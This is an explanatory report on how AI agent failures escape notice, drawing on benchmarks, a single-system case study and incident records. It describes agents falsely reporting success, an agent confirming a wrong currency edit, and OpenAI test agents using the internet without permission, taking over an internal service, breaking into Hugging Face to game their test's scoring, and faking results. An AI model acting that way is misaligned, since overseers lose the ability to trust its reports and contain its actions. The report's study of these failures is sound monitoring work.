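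Covering every live system would solve that problem but create a confidentiality problem. NHTSA can let companies keep only three fields confidential because the rest is the kind of information that police and crash databases already make public. Police don't record accounting errors, and a useful report of one would consist largely of a customer's private records.

Severity is also harder to judge for AI agents than for crashes. A company can classify a crash within the hour by whether an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. A wrong figure in a ledger may cost nothing, or a great deal if a lender relies on it, and nobody may know which for months. A reporting threshold of $1,000 per victim would miss small losses spread across many people. The threshold would have to apply to the total loss from a single fault, which a company can add up only after it has found the fault.

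A reporting duty triggered by notice could apply to AI agents unchanged, since customers, journalists and lawyers can complain about software as easily as about cars. It would achieve much less, though, because so many agent errors give nobody a reason to complain. Consumer Reports' proposal to base the duty on the ability to monitor would matter more for agents than for cars, because a company that hosts agents can record every action they take. Someone would still have to check samples of the work, since the records would show what an agent did but not whether it was right. Enforcement would also be harder. NHTSA looks for missing crash reports by reviewing police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but many agent errors would prompt none of these, and a daily fine is not much of a threat to a company whose omissions nobody can discover.

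Suppose an agent drops a payment from a ledger in March and an accountant finds the gap the following January. Nobody has notice of the error until then, so no company has broken a rule by not reporting it. If the accountant suspects the agent and emails a company on the list, that company would then have five days to report an error that is ten months old.

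## Agent failures that raise no alarm

Everything the company could see looked normal until the accountant found the gap in the ledger. Researchers have produced several kinds of failure like this in experiments. They could recognize the failures because they had set the tasks and could check the results. A company delegating real work rarely has that advantage. The researchers' percentages come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that are often chosen to be difficult. The experiments therefore show how agents fail and why nobody notices, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

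### Documents that degrade over repeated edits

Besides the Hack Club ledger, Laban and colleagues gave models documents from 51 other fields, including crystallography and music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents, and they tested 19 models on it.

To check an edited document, someone normally has to write out the correct version, which would have been very expensive for so many fields. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that a model could undo. For example, a model splits the ledger into separate files, then merges them in a new session with no memory of the first. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions.

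The researchers also wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower a model's score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. GPT 5.4 was a poor substitute for these programs. On the harder comparisons, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

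| Model | Average score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were leading models in spring 2026, and their final scores average about 75 out of 100. The researchers report the shortfall of about 25 points as corruption of 25% of document content, which doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

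A model would typically get through several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Averaged across runs, these losses look like a gradual buildup of small errors. Drops of at least 10 points account for about 80% of the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a drop in 6.5% of its runs after two interactions and in 38% after 20. A user who finds the first couple of edits perfect may therefore stop checking too soon.

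The better models' errors are also harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which can leave a file noticeably shorter, while leading models mostly kept the content but got some of it wrong.

In the main experiment, the models rewrote whole documents without using tools, so they weren't agents in the usual sense. The researchers repeated it with four OpenAI models that could read files, write files and run code. All four did slightly worse with these tools, and GPT 5.4's final score was 68.3. Document length had a larger effect than tool use. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

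A round trip can't show which of the two edits did the damage. It can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse. But the test may overstate the damage in ordinary use, because nobody reviewed the work between steps, as a careful user would. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a clarification from the researchers' employer, Microsoft Research, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools, and that Python code degraded by less than 1% on average.

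The 25% figure is probably too high for the best models of late 2026, given how much scores rose in the 16 months between the table's versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. But other experiments suggest the problem persists. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes one fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether a model updates the statements that depend on it. When those statements were implicit or freely worded, the best model missed roughly 30% of them. A user who checked only the sentence they had asked to change would see a correct edit and miss that the paper now contradicted itself.

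*WordInferBench* (November 2026) describes agents that edit a Word document by unpacking it, changing the code inside and repacking it. The change can look correct in the code, yet Word may fail to open the file or may silently discard the edit. The paper gives this as an example and doesn't report how often it happens. An agent that didn't reopen the document in Word could easily tell the user the edit was done.

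### False success

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the records it was meant to change show that it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from the public benchmark tau2-bench. The agents ran on eight models: GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini 3 models, GLM-5 and two Qwen models. Each task specifies what the company's database should contain at the end, so a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

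The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as signs of a false success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as signs of an honest failure. About a fifth of the messages fitted both groups or neither. A human reader agreed with the sorting for 91.5% of a sample of 200 sorted messages.

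| Type of task | Tasks | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | As a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. If an agent says a phone is working again when it isn't, the customer can say so. Advani offers this as a hypothesis for why false successes were so rare in these tasks, but the telecom figure rests on only 15 cases, and telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

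False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The sorting depends on wording, so Advani also used a second benchmark, AppWorld, in which agents record success or failure in a database field. Agents recorded 76% of 1,879 failed runs as successes. These runs came from much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two never recorded a failure, so their reports carried no information.

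### Why a second model misses it

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge's score is the probability that it finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, and giving the judge the full requirements of the task did not raise the best score.

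The judges gave too much weight to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave conversations that ended in a claim of completion completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. An agent that admitted it couldn't process a refund therefore looked worse than one that falsely claimed to have sent it. Removing the closing message helped only a little. In AppWorld, where there was no closing message, judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success.

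Advani got better results with much simpler programs, classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a conversation and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. On AppWorld, where they used the sequence of actions instead of words, the best scored 0.95. A company could use such a classifier to choose which conversations a person should check. When one flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer service conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms.

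Advani's comparison of that 72% with 13% for the best judge is unfair, because nearly half of the conversations in the judge's test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its conversations could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a better comparison and still favor the classifier.

The classifiers also work less well in new settings than those scores suggest. One trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.7. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.83. But labeling those examples requires someone to compare conversations with the database, so a company must first find some of its false successes without a classifier. Stronger models than these five might be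 better judges, but a transcript alone still doesn't show whether the money moved.

### How a refund goes missing

One of Advani's examples is an airline agent that tells a customer their reservation has been updated and $686 refunded to their card, but the database has no record of this. In the following hypothetical version, the booking change went through and only the refund is missing.

A customer asks to move to a cheaper flight and get the difference back. The agent finds the booking and changes it correctly. It should then call the tool that sends refunds, but it calls the tool that calculates them instead. That tool works as designed and returns $686 with no error. The agent treats this as confirmation and tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

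The customer says thank you, closes the chat and gives it five stars. The airline's monitoring shows a short conversation, no tool errors and a satisfied customer. A judge model reads the confident last message and passes the conversation. The finance department has no reason to investigate, because no refund was ever entered in the accounts, so they balance and no refund appears late.

The customer expects the money to take a week or so. If they check their card statement and complain, an employee will probably send the refund by hand, perhaps without asking why it never arrived. If they forget, they lose $686 and the airline doesn't know it owes them. The airline could discover the problem by comparing the refunds its agents promised with the refunds it paid, but only if somebody thinks to do so.

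### Wrong values without an error

In the refund example, the tool worked and the agent misused it. Tools can also give wrong answers. A price feed might return yesterday's price, or a search might leave out a result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice such errors.

Kraishan took 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, in areas such as file systems, share trading and travel booking, and introduced a fault into one tool call partway through each. In some trials the tool visibly failed by timing out, disappearing, or rejecting the request because a setting's name had changed. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. A language model that wasn't told whether there had been a fault then read the agent's response and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

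Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. The three loud faults called for different responses, but agents noticed each about equally often, which suggests they react mainly to the error message. To catch a quiet fault, they have to compare the value with something else they know, such as by checking whether a reported fuel level exceeds the size of the tank.

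Kraishan tried an obvious remedy on one pair of models, telling them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but it made no measurable difference. A short warning had helped in an earlier experiment, but those models only had to judge a single output, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem in the middle of a longer job.

Extra reasoning didn't help either. The comparison covered three model families, with one version of each that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than the others. They changed their next action more often but completed the task about as often. The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen.

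Quiet faults had little effect on the final state of the files and accounts the agents were working on. After a quiet fault, the final state matched that of a normal run 60.4% of the time, while two normal runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. However, the fault changed only what the agent read. An agent that misreads a customer's balance can give the customer a wrong answer while the database stays correct. Advani found false successes by comparing the database with the task, which would not detect this kind of error.

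The experiment is small, and the true rate for quiet faults could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 71%. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Kraishan inserted every fault, so the results don't show how often real tools return wrong values. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and two Qwen3 models, none among the strongest available when the results came out in October 2026.

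*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests newer models on a related weakness, in which a person supplies the wrong value. In one task, a finance employee pastes in a claim that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has changed from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records list 0.92 for the period, and only the external Treasury feed can show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol did not check the claim before telling a second agent to make the edit. It then confirmed that the file contained 0.88 and that nothing else had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the "live Treasury snapshot".

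GPT-5.6 Sol checked its work only against the request, which was wrong. At the new rate, a $10,000 price converts to €8,800 instead of €9,200, and every later conversion repeats the error. The model made damaging corrections like this in 35% of its runs. The benchmark consists of false accusations designed to provoke such corrections, so the rate in an ordinary office is presumably much lower.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

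Programmers can check an agent's code by running tests, which is more than most people can do with a ledger. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for code that passed its tests and was still insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Some tasks asked for a secure version of insecure code, and others for a repair to a known vulnerability in an open-source project. This produced 1,030 usable results, and the researchers put each one through four checks:

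1. Is the code valid Python?
2. Does it pass the available tests?
3. Does Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, report a serious one?
4. Does a scoring formula find signs that an attacker could exploit the code, such as outside input reaching a dangerous command?

They found 252 results that passed the first two checks and failed at least one of the others. They reviewed these by hand, rejected 82 as false alarms, and confirmed 170 as silent failures, 22 of which they rated critical.

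In one task, the original program built an operating system command from text that a user supplied. This works as long as the user types something harmless, like a file name. But an attacker can add a second command after the file name, and the computer will run both. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless text, so the code passed.

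Most often, in 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in the remaining 36 it added a defense that an attacker could get around. These weak defenses had the highest average exploitability score. They may also mislead a reviewer, who sees a check in the code and assumes the problem is solved.

Four of the systems divide the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. The reviewers rarely flagged the flaws. In one case the planning agent's plan didn't restrict which folders a user could read from, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because it matched the plan. However, the sample exaggerates how badly reviewers perform, because it excludes code that was secure after a reviewer caught a flaw and another agent fixed it. The 170 cases therefore can't show what share of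 flaws the reviewers caught.

Different systems often made the same mistake. On 26 of the tasks, at least three of the seven systems left or introduced the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. The shared mistakes may come from the model that all seven ran on, although the tasks themselves could also be the cause. Either way, agreement between several agents is weak evidence that their code is secure.

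The 16.5% figure (170 of 1,030) isn't the share of agents' code that is insecure, because every task involved security and, after the first 50, the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular flaws. Their automatic checks will also have missed some flaws. Stronger models probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o-mini did, but insecure code from any model will pass a test that tries only harmless input.

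## How late agent harms are found, and by whom

In these experiments, the researchers checked the agents' work as soon as it was done, but in everyday use nobody may check it for weeks. Wu recorded how long failures lasted in a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest and a weekly review, and sends the results to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord.

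### Eight weeks in one working system

Wu, who owns and operates the system, documented 22 incidents from April 9 to June 2, 2026, in which it failed for a time while every automated indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 checks that it was following its own rules. Nearly all of these tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents.

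Someone found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something seemed off, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis from the previous day. Wu began spending half an hour a week reading the output without touching any code, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did. Unit tests found almost none of the failures, partly because Wu included only silent incidents, and a fault caught by a test never became one.

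The shortest silence lasted 13 hours. It began when the assistant saved notes in a file whose name the software reserved for another purpose. While the file contained text, the model answered every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention, and the messaging software deleted the code before sending the reply. This was about as noticeable as an agent failure can be, because the user got no answers.

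In the longest case, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external drive were failing because the Mac's operating system had blocked access to the drive. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned blank results that the system recorded as normal. Wu calls the episode a 60-day investigation, so someone evidently knew about the failure for part of that time, and it went undetected for less than 60 days.

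How long a failure lasted depended more on where the fault lay than on how complicated the code was. Faults inside one piece of code usually showed up in a test or on the next run. The longest-lasting ones lay between components, such as a mismatch between the computer's actual schedule and the list of jobs it was supposed to run.

### The platform crisis that never happened

In four of the incidents, the system turned an error into believable text. One of them began with a nightly job that reads about 290 saved notes and looks for themes that connect them:

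1. Some text that the system had collected contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program that was writing a request to a language model, so only part of the request went out.
3. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request and returned an error message.
4. A logging function printed the error in the place where the program expected results, so the program saved error messages instead of findings from the notes.
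5. A language model then looked for themes in the saved material. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The real intrusion into Hugging Face came later and was unrelated. Every component had worked as designed, so no test failed. If the job had crashed, someone might have asked why the digest was missing, but the invented story removed that clue. The most important repair changed one line of code to send error messages where the program would not process them as results.

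Some of the false output looked fine, which made it hard for a reader to catch. When the language model failed during a weekly review, a backup routine sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had run. This passed casual inspection for weeks. Wu also had a language model criticize the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

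### Checks that mostly catch repeats

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the rule checks in place beforehand could have caught them. The checks would have prevented none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking that aspect of the system. Wu also found that the checks added after each incident would at least partly block the same kind of failure in future in 13 of the 15 cases.

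Learning from incidents therefore seems to have worked fairly well in this system once somebody noticed the failure. But the figure of 13 of 15 is a judgment about the new checks, not a count of the repeats they stopped. Fixing a fault in one place was often not enough. Two days after one such fix, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. The faults for which Wu added a scan of all the code had not returned by the end of the study on June 11, but some of those scans had been running for only a few weeks.

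Wu's collaborator, Claude, helped build the system, analyze the incidents and draft the paper. Nobody independent checked how they classified the failures. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and a busy office worker who receives 40 automated reports would probably notice less. Both the 70% and the delays come from one system and cover only failures that somebody eventually found.

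### Corrupted data

A wrong entry in a file can remain harmless until somebody relies on it. People usually discover it when they use the data and get an odd result, or when they compare the file with another record that should match.

Users discover an error through use only if it looks odd. One program in Wu's system worked only if a language model's answers always had the same number of lines. When the model left out a line, every later item moved up one place, and users received messages with a separator for a title, which was obviously wrong. If the wrong item had been a plausible amount of money, the user would have had no reason to question it. Faulty backups are especially hard to discover through use, because nobody needs a backup until the original is gone.

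Reconciliation can catch omissions as well as plausible-looking errors. Wu had built and tested a new daily analysis job and put it on the list of jobs, but nobody added it to the computer's schedule. The job never ran, so it produced no error message. Wu's remedy was a program that regularly compares the list with the schedule, as an accountant compares a ledger with a bank statement. It could also correct the schedule, but a fault in the program created duplicate entries three times before Wu restricted it to observing.

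The two records have to be independent. In another incident, 12 tests passed even though the live system sent three messages instead of four, because the test data was based on the same wrong assumption as the code. Likewise, if an agent writes both the ledger and the summary an accountant uses to check it, the two can match even when both are wrong.

Reconciliation also limits how long an error can go unnoticed, provided the comparison covers it. A company that compares its ledger with the bank statement every month should find a missing payment within about a month. If it waits for the annual audit, it may not find the error for a year.

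### Money: minutes or years

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) recounts the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Traders were watching those prices and could compare them with those from a few minutes earlier. It also mentions a much slower case, in which pricing algorithms at German fuel stations reacted to one another and prices rose. Neither case involved language-model agents, but the fuel stations show how long a financial harm can go unnoticed even when every price is public.

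Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the reports from January 2016 to December 2018 to study pricing software that learns from past prices and sales and became widely available in 2017.

There was no public record of which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how many times a day a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks of each other. Most of the changes came in mid-2017.

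Stations that adopted the software might also have differed from other stations in other ways, such as having better managers. So the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters supported it. A decision at headquarters should not depend on who manages one station.

They then looked at margins, the gap between the wholesale price and the price at the pump. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a liter if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had.

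Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarized a later version of the study, which used four measures of pricing behavior instead of three. The estimates changed quite a lot:

| | Assad and colleagues, 2021 | Later version, from Clark and Ershov |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that adopted | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in adopters' margins | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every local station adopted | about 38%, in two-station markets | almost 40%, in two- and three-station markets |

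In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad and colleagues (2024) again reported their main finding that margins rose only for gas stations with competitors, and in small markets only if every station had adopted algorithmic pricing.

According to the 2021 version, margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. The researchers think the algorithms needed that time to learn that undercutting a rival doesn't pay. Once both stations in a market used the software, each became more likely to match a price cut immediately with one of its own, so neither gained much by cutting first. This can happen without any agreement between the companies. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct, and point out that a company adopting such software on its own would not break competition law in most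 countries.

The researchers were presenting their results by 2020, about three years after most of the adopting stations had switched to the pricing software. Very roughly, the harm began a year after the switch and went undetected for two more. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, average fuel prices rose by 4 cents a liter, or €2 on a 50-liter tank. Drivers could see what they paid but not what they would have paid without the software. The stations knew their own margins but had no reason to report a problem.

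An AI agent that bought supplies for a company and regularly overpaid by 2% would be hard to catch. The payments would match the invoices, so the company would notice only if it compared the prices it paid with what other buyers paid.

### Intruders in company networks

If an agent writes a security hole into a program, an attack often reveals it, but the attack may also go unnoticed. The best available measurements cover intrusions in general, not just those that exploit agents' code. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. Intruders went undetected in a network for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in the previous report. The victim organization found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, and in the rest the evidence came from outside the organization.

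Unlike spies, intruders who want a ransom eventually have to announce themselves. Intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. Those using a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, the records of how it began are gone. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median to a subset of intruders who hide in network equipment that security software doesn't usually monitor.

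These figures include only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. They also count time from when the intruder gets in, so they leave out any time that a security hole was open before then.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Others come from OpenAI's technical report and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

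| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and sees agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to the test and advise that it can continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
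| July 7 | Security tests resume |
| July 9–13 | Agents carry out the attack on Hugging Face, reaching its live systems on July 11 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents |
| July 17 | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own network |
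| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, in the week of July 13 and within about five days of the agents reaching its live systems. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. The agents had spread through the systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but on July 16 it still did not know which model was behind them.

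OpenAI saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before it made the connection. Its monitoring partly worked, since alerts went off and people investigated them. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the messages mattered. The decision on June 27 to let the test continue was a misjudgment about something staff had already detected.

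OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between their incidents only when they compared records. While investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server to OpenAI on its own. But the July 19 alert was about later activity inside OpenAI's network, so if the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have continued to believe it was only a customer concerned about the intrusion.

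Some of the agents' other activity was less conspicuous. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents used six exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI believes this was a separate episode, and Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention it. Forlini reports that the models had broken into accounts on four services in all, and that OpenAI planned to notify the owners. Presumably some of the owners had not noticed the break-ins.

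*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to an extract on the website beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and did not pay them.

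The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick or tamper with it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which recorded what the agents did to its systems but not why.

Agents had deliberately faked results in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were easy-to-spot trials, and the investigators found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records. Even so, anyone who uses an agent's transcript to investigate it has to consider that the agent may have tampered with the transcript.

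OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between July 7 and 13. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the intrusion had spread or how well OpenAI had investigated it, and they could not check OpenAI's report before it came out. The explanation of why OpenAI missed the earlier signs therefore comes only from OpenAI.

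## What public records of agent incidents contain and leave out

Few people will read the transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators, so anyone else who wants to learn from agents' failures has to rely on public records. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which contributors and editors compile, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both get most of their material from the press.

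### How an event gets in

An event usually enters the AIID when someone reads a news article about it and submits the article. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one, or falls outside the database's scope. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend heavily on what a fairly small group of people happen to read.

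The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and events that are neither, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and a later article is likely to appear as a separate event. This makes its larger totals (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by Mengesha and colleagues' count) hard to compare with the AIID's.

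The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions that AIID editors ask. Was there a specific event? Can the editors identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the event? Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm? Is the evidence adequate?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) ordinarily counts a robotaxi collision, an unsafe maneuver or a blocked ambulance as an incident, so its scope is wider than that of NHTSA's crash reporting order. Its guide normally excludes errors that stay inside testing or private drafts, demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited, and routine outages.

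The ledger with a missing payment would fail the test because no public source describes it. The rise in German fuel prices would probably fail the first question. If a study finds a pattern but doesn't identify particular events, the guide classifies it as an "issue", not an incident. These rules make sense for a collection of incidents, but they exclude a lot of diffuse harm.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each filter passed half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would get in. They give a fatal self-driving crash investigated by a regulator as an example of an event that is likely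 to get in. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, and its owner replaces it before anyone identifies the pattern.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that journalists favor stories that are novel or emotive, or that involve measurable harm such as a death, and so are unlikely to cover many technical failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because they rarely produce a single event to report.

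Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures may get less attention as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

For robotaxis, researchers can use mandatory crash reports to partly get around these problems. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. They extrapolated some of the mileage from industry figures, so the size of the fall is uncertain. For most other kinds of AI harm, they found no public figures on how much people use the systems.

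### What news reports can't explain

A news report may establish that an AI system caused harm without giving engineers enough detail to prevent a repeat. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and concluded that it falls short of its original aim of helping developers avoid one another's mistakes. They contrast most of its entries with the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Regulators published their investigations of that crash, and another researcher identified 24 sources of risk from them.

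The AIID's editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting public responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began.

McGregor (2026), who founded the database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why companies have contributed so little. A candid account of how a product hurt someone can help other engineers, but it can also help a lawyer suing the company, who may be able to obtain it through discovery. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That could make the products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public record.

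### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog built specifically for agent incidents. Kumar and four colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

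Each record needs a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. The rule keeps out rumors, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and the researchers did not reproduce the failures themselves.

They also separate realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, which is a realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the email's malicious content. The registry counts this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

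The registry contains 44 records of physical autonomous systems that don't run on generative AI, a category that includes robotaxis. Of these, 43 (98%) involved realized harm. In another 336 records, a system built on generative AI took the action, and only 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm.

It would be easy to conclude that agents' failures are usually harmless, but the full catalog suggests a different explanation:

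| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a security flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
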